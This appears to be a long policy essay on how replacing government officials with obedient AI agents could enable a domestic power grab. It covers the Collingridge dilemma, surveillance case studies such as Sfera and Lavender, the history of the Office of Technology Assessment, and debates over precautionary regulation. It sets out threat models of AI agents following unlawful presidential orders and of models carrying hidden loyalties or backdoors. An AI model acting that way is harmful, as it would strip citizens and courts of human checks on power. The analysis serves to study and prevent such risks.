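Suppose a government has 10,000 officials who issue licences, freeze bank accounts and choose whom to audit. It gradually replaces them with AI agents that obey the president. An unlawful order normally passes through 100 officials, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. If the government later wants its human staff back, every five officials can train one recruit a year, and recruits can train others the following year. These figures are illustrative.

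| Share replaced | Officials left | Chance that someone exposes an unlawful order | Time to rebuild the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 87% | none |
| 5% | 9,500 | 85% | 1 year |
| 40% | 6,000 | 70% | 3 years |
| 90% | 1,000 | 18% | 13 years |

At 5%, the agents renew licences and check forms. Ministers know the agents' speed, cost and error rate. Nobody knows how the agents would respond to an unlawful order from the president because they have never received one, though an exercise could test this. Critics can argue from principle but cannot point to a victim. Reversing the deployment would mean ending a contract and hiring 500 people, while experienced officials still do the same work.

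At 40%, the agents help decide whom to audit. Someone notices that the opposition's donors face more audits than other people, which might be a coincidence. The table suggests that an abuse would still probably come out, but it assumes that the agents are spread evenly across the government. A president who wanted secrecy would send the order to an office staffed only by agents. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly warn that officials may come to rely on AI for their most controversial acts. They add that AI agents could act too quickly for courts to intervene. If the agents froze a thousand accounts overnight, the owners could only sue afterwards, and such remedies are hard to win against the federal government.

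Reversal at this stage takes three years and a budget fight, because the government has already spent its savings elsewhere. A version of the hedging circle may also have started, in which the ministry stopped recruiting because it expected to need fewer people, and now needs more agents because it has too few people. But the legislature can still cut off funding for the agents, and courts can still find human officials to enforce their rulings.

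At 90%, the danger is clear. The president ignores a court ruling and the agents keep working. The legislature votes to bring back human officials, but the president controls the systems that would advertise the jobs and pay the recruits. Rebuilding the staff would take thirteen years even with the president's full cooperation.

As cars became more common, evidence of their harm grew, because more vehicles made more smog and chemists could measure it. Here, wider use also removes the people who would have supplied the evidence, which is a problem the original dilemma doesn't have. The public might see the danger at 90% only because the president no longer bothered to hide it.

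The percentages are not thresholds, because a handful of agents that control payments and police dispatch could matter more than thousands that answer letters. The example is also too pessimistic about how long a reversal would take. Human loyalists can obstruct a new government for years, but an engineer might need only a day to change whose orders the agents follow. If the president lost an election and left, the successor could correct the whole system almost at once, or keep the same power. AI can therefore make a reversal technically very easy but politically dependent on one person's choice.

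### Effects that people can already see

The early stages need not be a time of complete ignorance. In June 2026 Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in countries ranging from liberal democracies to closed autocracies:

- Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras, in more than 6,000 American cities
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
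- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in China's Xinjiang region
- Sfera, a facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro

They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They found the same six features enabling authoritarian practices across different types of regime, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ sharply between regime types. The six were overreliance on automation, the merging of large data sets, the use of civil or military systems for new purposes, gaps in oversight, users who ignored the rules, and harm to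 protected groups.

Sfera shows how a system's purpose can change. Moscow presented it as a convenient way to pay for metro rides, but by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

The Israeli military's use of Lavender shows why counting the remaining officials can mislead. The military said that analysts checked whether each target met legal criteria, but investigative journalists reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and confirmed only that it was male. A government could keep all 10,000 of its officials and still lose most of their value as a safeguard if they approved whatever the software recommended.

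Only SlimmeCheck was formally dismantled. Amsterdam had piloted the system and audited it for bias, and officials could show that it performed worse than the method it was meant to replace. This closely fits Collingridge's advice, because the city found the error early and still had an alternative. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, though nobody has confirmed this. The other four systems are expanding. Flock's network may be especially hard to undo because police forces, businesses and residents' associations each run their own part of it, so no single decision could close it.

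The comparison cannot show how often AI systems lead to authoritarian practices, because Sania and colleagues chose surveillance and predictive policing systems and looked for harmful features. They left it to later research to study features that might counteract the harmful ones. Much of the technical information was also secret. None of the six systems replaced a large part of a government's staff, so the study is better evidence about surveillance and weak human review than about the later stages of the example. The study does show that legislators who want to act early have real cases to learn from.

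### Technologies that societies controlled anyway

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that history refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Coal power was deeply entrenched, yet tighter controls helped cut the estimated number of Americans it killed through respiratory illness from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. The article cautions that late control counts as success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse first. The equivalent condition in politics is that institutions outlast the abuse, as Congress did in the 1970s.

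Nuclear power is a more awkward case for Collingridge, who regarded it as the clearest example of his dilemma. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, so they added several layers of protection. The article judges the industry's overall safety record a remarkable success despite Chernobyl. Civil aviation took a similar approach, and both industries had a few competent operators and almost no political opposition to strict safety. Military AI might also have few suppliers and buyers, which would make layered protection practical. But a nuclear operator never gains from a meltdown, whereas the person in charge of an army's AI might gain a great deal from a coup, so protection against a power grab has to work even when the operator wants it to fail.

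New technologies can also cause harm in familiar ways, which people can foresee early. The article points out that even a disruptive invention doesn't change the periodic table, so chemists can often predict what its waste will do. Similarly, people knew long before AI that a ruler with a personally loyal army is dangerous. The details are harder to predict. The article ranks risks that depend on social and political reactions among the most difficult to manage, and it describes AI as so loosely defined that rules may cover too much or too little.

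Early knowledge doesn't guarantee early control, as leaded petrol shows. Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale challenged the claim that it was harmless to the public, but a federal commission endorsed it in 1925. Half a century passed before the hazards became impossible to ignore, Sutton writes in *Chemistry World*. Collingridge studied how one expert, Robert Kehoe, came to dominate research on lead in the 1930s, and how his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. No level of lead appears to be harmless to a child's developing brain, according to a European Environment Agency history of the subject. Legislators could face the same difficulty with AI if the companies that sell it to governments also do most of the research on whether it would obey an unlawful order.

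### More than one moment to act

A government will probably adopt AI through hundreds of contracts, and it can use what it has learned each time it renews one. It may therefore get more than one chance to act, although the Collingridge dilemma can seem to allow only one, before a society knows enough. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) observes that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" meant. He also wanted people to keep scrutinising technologies after they became entrenched. The chance to learn between contracts is a good argument against trying to write every rule at the start. However, each contract may look too small to be worth a fight, so a government could reach 40% adoption without anyone having decided that it should.

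*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: keep rules flexible enough to change as knowledge improves, or try to predict a technology's effects sooner. Several parliaments have set up offices for this kind of prediction. Flexibility, which Collingridge valued highly, carries a particular risk when the danger comes from an incumbent. A president who can quickly relax a rule in response to new evidence can also relax it to prepare for a coup. Ford's ban on assassinations had this flaw, since any later president could lift it. Limits on a government's use of AI should therefore be hard for the executive alone to remove, even though the use itself should be easy to reverse.

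Acting early can also make safeguards easier to agree on, because no one yet knows who will benefit. Collingridge treated ignorance as an obstacle to control and missed this advantage. In 2022, members of both American parties supported new rules for counting electoral votes without knowing who would win the next presidential election. Similarly, while AI agents do only 5% of a government's work, each party can imagine its opponents in charge when agents do the other 95% too. A party that already commands the agents and expects to keep them has much less reason to agree to a limit.

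## What technology assessment offices have foreseen and changed

In October 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to reduce the kind of ignorance that Collingridge later described. OTA's job was to tell legislators early about a technology's probable benefits and harms, so that they could consider them when writing laws. It operated until 1995. In the mid-1980s it published two reports on how computers were changing what the government could learn about citizens, and enough time has passed to compare their predictions with what happened.

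### How the office worked

From the early 1960s, members of Congress complained that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out that committees often heard evidence on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend its money. In 1972 Representative Charles Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the office, says many people saw it as part of Congress's effort to reassert itself against President Nixon.

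Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. Any congressional committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for.

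Russell Peterson, OTA's second director, wanted the office to be more independent and drew up its own list of priorities. This was closer to the original idea of early warning, but committees wanted help with the bills in front of them. An office that waits for requests will mostly study what legislators already worry about.

From 1985 OTA could employ at most 143 people, and it relied heavily on contractors. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and over its lifetime it produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents. These set out the advantages and drawbacks of different options without recommending one. That suited members of Congress who wanted to make up their own minds, but it also meant that OTA never campaigned for its findings.

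### The surveillance reports

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) at the request of a House subcommittee on civil liberties and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. OTA held a workshop with FBI officials, a prosecutor, civil liberties lawyers and Christopher Pyle, the former intelligence officer who had exposed the army's domestic spying. It also sent a questionnaire to federal agencies. Of the 142 agency divisions that replied, 35 used surveillance technology or planned to. The FBI used nine kinds and planned to add eight more.

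The main wiretapping law dated from 1968 and protected conversations that a human ear could overhear. OTA found that the law did not clearly cover mobile or digital calls, and did not cover data passing between computers at all. Someone could intercept an e-mail at five stages, from the sender's terminal to the e-mail company's files, and the law offered little or no protection at most of them.

Three of the divisions planned to use expert systems or artificial intelligence for surveillance, though none did yet. OTA also noted that video surveillance took a lot of labour because somebody had to watch the film. It expected computers that could recognise shapes and movements to do much of this work, making video surveillance more attractive. The present argument about AI-enabled power grabs relies on the same mechanism, with AI replacing the labour of soldiers and officials as well as that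 of people watching film.

Federal agencies told OTA of 85 computerised systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, with about 288 million records on 114 million people, though the count of people may include duplicates. None supplied figures on how accurate the records were. In its most far-reaching finding, OTA concluded that the government could already link such systems into the equivalent of a national surveillance database. The Secret Service, for example, kept a file of about 125 people it considered dangerous in an FBI database, and learned where they were when police checked their names. OTA described how the government could extend this tracking to food stamp applications, travel and credit card purchases, though it called these examples hypothetical.

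The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1986) warned that agencies were rapidly creating a national database in practice, without any law to establish one, by comparing their records electronically. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stopped an agency from using personal information for a new purpose without consent. But the Act made an exception for any "routine use" compatible with the original purpose, and agencies had turned this exception into a catch-all.

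OTA's foresight had large gaps. The 1985 study was unclassified, so it left out the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA, whose technology had prompted Frank Church's warning ten years earlier. OTA also expected ISDN, a digital telephone standard that few American homes ever adopted, to create new opportunities for surveillance. And it treated surveillance as a balance between citizens' liberties and investigators' needs, an approach that works for an overzealous police force but leaves out a president who wants surveillance records in order to stay in office.

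### What Congress did with them

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act became law in October 1986, a year after OTA's first report, but OTA did not start the process that led to it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), that process began in 1984, when Senator Patrick Leahy asked the attorney general whether the wiretap law covered e-mail. The Justice Department replied that it depended on whether people had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which it admitted was not always clear. Leahy and Representative Robert Kastenmeier introduced identical bills in September 1985, a few weeks before OTA published its report.

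Kastenmeier also chaired the House subcommittee that had asked for OTA's study, so the study and the bill grew out of the same concern. The Senate committee quoted OTA's findings on e-mail to show a gap in the law. OTA supplied evidence to legislators who had already decided to act.

The bill also had powerful supporters. AT&T, IBM and dozens of other companies and trade groups backed its principles, and the committee thought legal uncertainty might be discouraging customers from using new services. The Justice Department supported it because it let investigators get wiretaps for more crimes and made it easier to follow suspects who kept changing telephones. OTA's other options had no such coalition, and most fared worse.

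| Option OTA set out | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Protect all telephone calls alike | Protected mobile calls in 1986 but left out the radio part of cordless calls until 1994 |
| Protect e-mail at every stage as strongly as first-class post | Required a warrant for stored messages up to 180 days old but allowed easier access to older ones |
| Hold video surveillance to the wiretap standard or a higher one | Did not pass a 1985 bill that dealt with it |
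| Require congressional approval for each use of databases for surveillance | Did not adopt this |
| Create a data protection board | Set up boards inside individual agencies in 1988, for some uses only |

The last of these choices mattered most for later events. OTA had weighed where to place a data protection board. A board inside a department might depend too much on it. A board that reported to the president would have more influence, but a president could easily politicise it. One that reported to Congress would be independent of the agencies but might lose touch with how they worked.

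Congress chose the weakest position. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) explains that the 1988 law required each agency that compared records to set up its own board to approve the comparisons. The law exempted several kinds of matching for law enforcement and intelligence. Three years later, *In Support of a Data Protection Board in the United States* (Rotenberg, 1991) still argued for an independent board.

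### The database, forty years later

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a Pentagon research agency proposed Total Information Awareness, a programme to search financial, medical, travel and other personal records on a huge scale for patterns that might precede terrorism. Congress ended its funding in 2003 after a public outcry, but some of the research moved to a group that worked with the NSA.

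In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos", and his Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began combining their data. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) describes a whistleblower's report that DOGE engineers had filled backpacks with laptops, each with access to a different agency's systems. A White House spokesman confirmed that DOGE was combining data from several agencies but did not say which data. At least 12 lawsuits alleged violations of the Privacy Act. But Brookings suggests the government could arguably build a central database and still follow the Act's procedures if each agency published the right "routine use" notice, a loophole OTA had described in 1986.

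*Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) cites a case that comes closer to a power grab than anything in OTA's reports. In January 2026 the Justice Department revealed in court papers that two DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had secretly been in touch with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. One had signed an agreement that may have involved comparing Social Security data with voter rolls.

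OTA therefore described the mechanism correctly, but it deserves only part of the credit. According to the privacy group EPIC, Congress had feared a central database since the 1960s, when President Johnson's administration proposed one. OTA contributed by showing that agencies no longer needed a central computer, because they could get the same result by linking the ones they had. It could not predict when a government would try this on a large scale. Legislators who ignored the warning in 1986 would have seen little reason to regret it for years, and many of them had left Congress by the time it mattered.

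### How Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut the cost of government. OTA was an easy target for cuts. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, praised its work but said other agencies could do it. Opponents of closing OTA replied that the General Accounting Office employed auditors and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' questions.

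A full OTA report could take 18 months or more, and critics complained that some appeared after Congress had made its decision. Many Republicans also thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, who had dominated Congress for most of OTA's existence.

OTA's fiercest dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 study for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter, later a secretary of defense, doubted that the shield would work as promised. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, in a paper that also praised the office's independence and quality controls. OTA's director sent the study to three outside analysts, who told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. The dispute shows how hard it is to assess a president's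 favourite project and keep the trust of the president's party. An office that studied how a president might seize power would face that difficulty in every report.

Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service, which would have cut about 50 of 190 jobs and a third of the budget. Congress instead stopped funding OTA, which closed on 29 September 1995, but never repealed the law that created it. OTA's evenly divided board gave each party a say in what it studied but did not protect the office in a budget vote, which needed only a simple majority.

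### European offices and their influence

The British and German parliaments created similar offices about the time OTA was at its largest. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 and is best known for briefings of about four pages. Their short length addresses the complaint that OTA was too slow, but leaves less room for original research. Germany's Bundestag has paid a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its technology assessment office since 1990. A parliamentary committee chooses the topics and tries to reach agreement across parties.

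Technology assessment offices are good at tracing how a crisis would unfold. A German report from 2011 described how water, fuel and food supplies would fail one after another within days during a long power cut. Emergency planners could use the report without knowing when or why the power would fail. Researchers could trace an AI-enabled power grab in the same way, by asking which systems a plotter would need first and who could still switch them off.

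Finland gives the job to legislators themselves, through the Committee for the Future, which its parliament created in 1993. The committee's 17 members choose most of their own subjects and prepare parliament's response to the government's reports on the future. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* calls the power to set its own agenda one of the committee's main strengths, a power that OTA largely lacked. But the committee does not regularly take part in examining bills. Tynkkynen, in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, asks whether the committee really affects society and concedes that some members of parliament regard it as second tier.

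Researchers have found little firm evidence either way. *Political institutions and long term policymaking* calls even the basic routes by which parliamentary foresight might reach policy "largely uncharted". The best measurement so far is in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025), which used speeches to estimate how much Finnish legislators focused on the future before, during and after they served on the committee. It found a statistically significant but modest effect. Comparing legislators with their earlier selves rules out the explanation that the committee attracts people who always talk about the future, but some may have joined just as their interest was growing. Talking more about the future also doesn't necessarily lead to different laws.

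Other measures of an office's influence are no more reliable. Counting reports measures only its output. Counting citations would credit OTA with the 1986 privacy law, although the bills were introduced before its report. A count of disasters would also miss any that a warning helped prevent. This uncertainty weakens the case for relying on foresight bodies, but it also means that nobody has shown them to be useless.

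### Who would study a domestic power grab today

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, took over part of OTA's work. It completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, beginning with one on fingerprint, face and other biometric checks at the border. In 2019 it created a science and technology office and planned to expand its staff from 49 analysts to 140. In 2021 it published a framework for checking whether federal agencies use AI accountably. GAO works for Congress, and its remit is broad enough to cover the use of AI to evade legal limits on a president, but it has no instruction to look for such use.

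Supporters of OTA have tried several times to bring it back. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board.

Governments have created institutes to test AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers stressed the risks of AI being used for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also studies whether people could lose control of AI. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to examine risks to national security, including back doors and other hidden behaviour in AI systems from hostile countries.

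Neither of these announced mandates covers a seizure of power by the country's own leaders or by a domestic company. Technical limits don't explain the omission, since a test that finds a back door planted in Beijing might also find a secret loyalty planted in California. Both institutes belong to the executive branch, so ministers or the president's appointees decide what they look for. OTA's worry about a data protection board that answered to the president applies to them too.

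The parliamentary offices also have no standing instruction to study domestic power grabs, although a legislature could ask them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants governments at every level to run exercises on how they would govern if advanced AI were everywhere. An exercise in which a president gives unlawful orders to AI agents would be a natural addition. A foresight body could use the results to draft rules in advance. OTA's e-mail findings were useful in 1986 because they were ready when Congress wanted them. Similarly, even if legislators did nothing until a failed power grab frightened them, they would have a bill ready and a better chance of passing reform before the next attempt.

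Trahan's report proposes a body that could also detect abuse. It would belong to Congress, either as part of GAO or as a new office, and agencies' computer systems would automatically send it records of how officials used high-risk personal data. Her office published the plan in February 2026, expecting the Supreme Court to end the independence of watchdogs inside the executive branch, and the Court largely did so four months later. Automatic records could partly replace human insiders as a source of evidence, but only if nobody could falsify them. Congress would also have to keep funding the body when the president's party controlled both chambers. A majority that wanted to protect the president could close it by cutting its funding, as an earlier majority did to OTA.

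## The case against regulating speculative harms

A foresight office can describe a danger, as OTA did with linked databases in 1986, but legislators still have to decide how much evidence they need before they restrict anyone. Critics of early safeguards think the evidence for AI-enabled power grabs falls well short. No one is known to have carried one out, and no one can say how likely one is. Rules against such power grabs would burden companies, agencies and the public from the first day.

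People who want to regulate speculative harms often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved a harm. These rules differ so much that a legislator can sensibly accept one and reject another.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version treats a plausible chance of grave harm as itself a reason to restrict a technology. The strongest requires innovators to prove that a technology is safe before anyone may use it. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners endorsed a rule of this kind in the Wingspread Statement of 1998.

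Suppose a finance ministry wants AI agents to control government payments. Under the mildest version, the minister cannot reject a safeguard merely because no AI has yet helped anyone seize power. Under the second, the possibility that the agents might cut off a court's funding on one person's order is enough to justify requiring another official's approval. Under the third, the ministry cannot use the agents until the supplier proves that they have no hidden loyalty and would refuse an unlawful order.

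No supplier can prove that today, so the third version amounts to a ban here. It works better for medicines because regulators can accept clinical trials as proof, whereas nobody can run a comparable trial for a coup. Since 1938, American manufacturers have had to show that new drugs are safe. The year before, an untested liquid medicine had killed more than a hundred people.

### When every choice carries a risk

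Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that carries an unproven risk of serious harm. But regulating and doing nothing both carry such risks, so applying the principle consistently would rule out every option. Keeping a new drug off the market, for example, spares some patients its side effects, but others die because they can't get it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a possible gain.

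Suppose a legislature worried about loyal AI systems bans automated decisions about individuals. Human officials would keep making those decisions, sometimes slowly or arbitrarily. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that Colombians seeking asylum in one American court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another. A well-tested AI system might treat them more evenly. Rozenshtein (2025) warns about presidential power in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, but even he acknowledges that automated enforcement could be more consistent, accurate and just than human enforcement.

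The ban would also protect people from bad software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 welfare recipients using a crude automated calculation. As Sunstein would predict, both banning and not banning carry serious risks, so strong precaution cannot settle the matter.

Human discretion also allows both arbitrary decisions and refusals of unlawful orders. A judge who can reject nearly every asylum claim can also refuse an unlawful instruction from the president, and automation removes both freedoms. A legislature could partly separate them by letting AI process licences, tax returns and benefit claims while requiring independent officials to approve arrests, frozen accounts and the use of force. This gives up far fewer of automation's benefits than a general ban and keeps people in the roles where a plotter would most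 need obedience, although officials may still approve whatever the software recommends.

### A narrower rule for catastrophes

Sunstein thought governments should sometimes act before a harm is proven. For catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, he proposed the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He added that governments should consider what a precaution costs and whether it creates a catastrophic risk of its own. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that it is also worth paying extra to avoid irreversible harm, because this keeps choices open until people know more. Since everything is irreversible in some trivial sense, he limited this argument to serious losses.

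Power grabs fit this narrower principle better than most harms do. The deaths under Pinochet could not be undone when his regime ended, and a ruler who closes the courts removes a means of correcting the mistake. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) applies maximin to AI in general. Tokson argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulation that meaningfully reduces the risk is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits. But he is writing about human extinction, and the expert estimates he relies on don't cover coups.

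Maximin can also fail to favor one policy over another. If a government leaves AI companies alone, the worst outcome may be an army secretly loyal to a company executive. If it gives one agency control of every advanced model, the worst outcome may be a president who uses the agency to seize power. These outcomes are about equally bad, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either policy.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that anyone who invokes the principle must specify how serious the harm is, how much evidence is enough, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be consistent, meaning that the same principle, with the same standard of evidence, does not forbid it. Among precautions that pass this test, Steel prefers the one with the fewest harmful side effects. He thinks cutting greenhouse gas emissions passes because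 a plausible mechanism connects emissions to catastrophe, while none connects sensible cuts to a comparable catastrophe.

If the harm is the loss of elected government and a plausible mechanism counts as enough evidence, the agency that controls every model fails Steel's test, because a president could plausibly use it to cause the same harm. A law that stops any single official from using military AI inside the country does much better. This law also carries a risk, because a plotter with secretly loyal machines would benefit if the law kept all other machines idle, but the legislature could reduce that risk by letting a court or its own leaders authorise a defence. The test thus gives the guidance that Sunstein found missing, but its results depend heavily on which mechanisms count as plausible.

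### A conjectural mechanism

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that arguments about catastrophic AI risk can support restrictive policies. In their April 2025 Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero. One of their examples is an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth until astronomers observed it for longer. They also object to the use of probabilities, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases to work from, as car insurers do, nor known rules, as poker players do. The forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

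*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (Garfinkel 2022) gives a reason to distrust persistent worries. Suppose someone hears of ten possible catastrophes and gives each a 10% chance of being real. Careful study would probably dispel about nine of these worries, but the risks that are hard to study stay at 10% however long people think about them. The remaining worries will therefore include many that are merely hard to analyse. Secret loyalties are very hard to study from outside a company, so continued worry about them is weak evidence that the danger is real. Garfinkel's argument doesn't lower the 10%, though, and few people would ignore a 10% chance of losing their democracy.

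The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect much faster progress, argues that estimates of ordinary risks are uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider nuclear war a speculative risk, yet on one forecasting site the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The forecasters also recall that in early 2020 some commentators dismissed the danger of a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. They admit that other scares came to nothing, but argue that great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were certainly absent.

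Power grabs are less speculative than extinction. Historians have recorded hundreds of coups, and some leaders clearly want more power than the law allows. No one has yet tested whether AI systems will carry out orders that soldiers and officials have refused, but an army could find out in an exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal, so they have reason to welcome such exercises. Hidden loyalties in AI systems are more speculative, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

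Governments can also study how bad an event would be without knowing how likely it is. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurance is poorly suited to power grabs, because many policies exclude losses from insurrection or "usurped power", and the victims might have no court in which to claim. But a government could study the damage without insurers, much as the German parliament's office did for a long power cut.

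### Misdirected rules and neglected harms

Lawmakers can respond to a real danger with a badly aimed rule. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always be able to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

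Encryption also protects reporters and opposition politicians from surveillance, so the attempt to keep it from criminals would have weakened a defence against power grabs. Rules that keep strong AI from possible plotters could have the same effect. They would also keep it from people who might use it to expose a plot, and would widen the capability gap that Forethought calls exclusive access.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue* that speculation about existential risk distracts from regulating present harms. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, caused harm without a superintelligence or an AI with hidden loyalties. They would rather study how institutions embed AI in society than the worst conceivable outcome.

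It is less clear that distant dangers have crowded out present ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that papers on problems like bias outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observed in May 2026 that the federal government had not yet taken concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. Congress seems to have trouble passing any AI law, whatever danger it addresses. The same systems can also be used for both present abuses and power grabs. Moscow's police used a metro payment system to detain protesters, and a record of who ordered each search would help expose misuse on any scale. Bareis and colleagues recommend asking how institutions embed AI, which is also a good way to find out who could command it in a crisis.

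Safeguards can also deprive people of useful services. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises resistance to self-driving cars, which it notes are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice. In government, each extra approval would make people wait longer for a pension or a permit. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, warns that badly executed plans could backfire. It advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

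### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals follow from their view of how AI will spread. Their 2025 Knight Institute essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to turn inventions into products and organisations have to learn to use them. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

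They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists protecting democratic institutions as one of four kinds of resilience. They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep capabilities from spreading, governments would have to license models, restrict what researchers publish, and tighten these rules as AI improved.

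Kapoor and Narayanan see signs of such control in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The company had tried to set the kind of limit that might hinder a power grab, and the executive branch punished it with a power meant for national security.

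The 2026 Knight Institute essay identifies three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people on the basis of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Safeguards against power grabs vary widely in how many they have.

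| Safeguard | Anticipates harm | Burdens people not responsible for it | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute requiring two independent officials to approve domestic use of military AI | Yes | No | No |
| Statute requiring AI companies to admit auditors who look for hidden loyalties | Yes | Yes, at honest companies | No |
| Statute requiring a licence to release any advanced model | Yes | Yes | No |
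| Emergency order by a president limiting who may use advanced models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rules that bind presidents and generals therefore need less justification than rules that bind software companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle protects citizens, but it does not give a general the right to command an army of robots alone.

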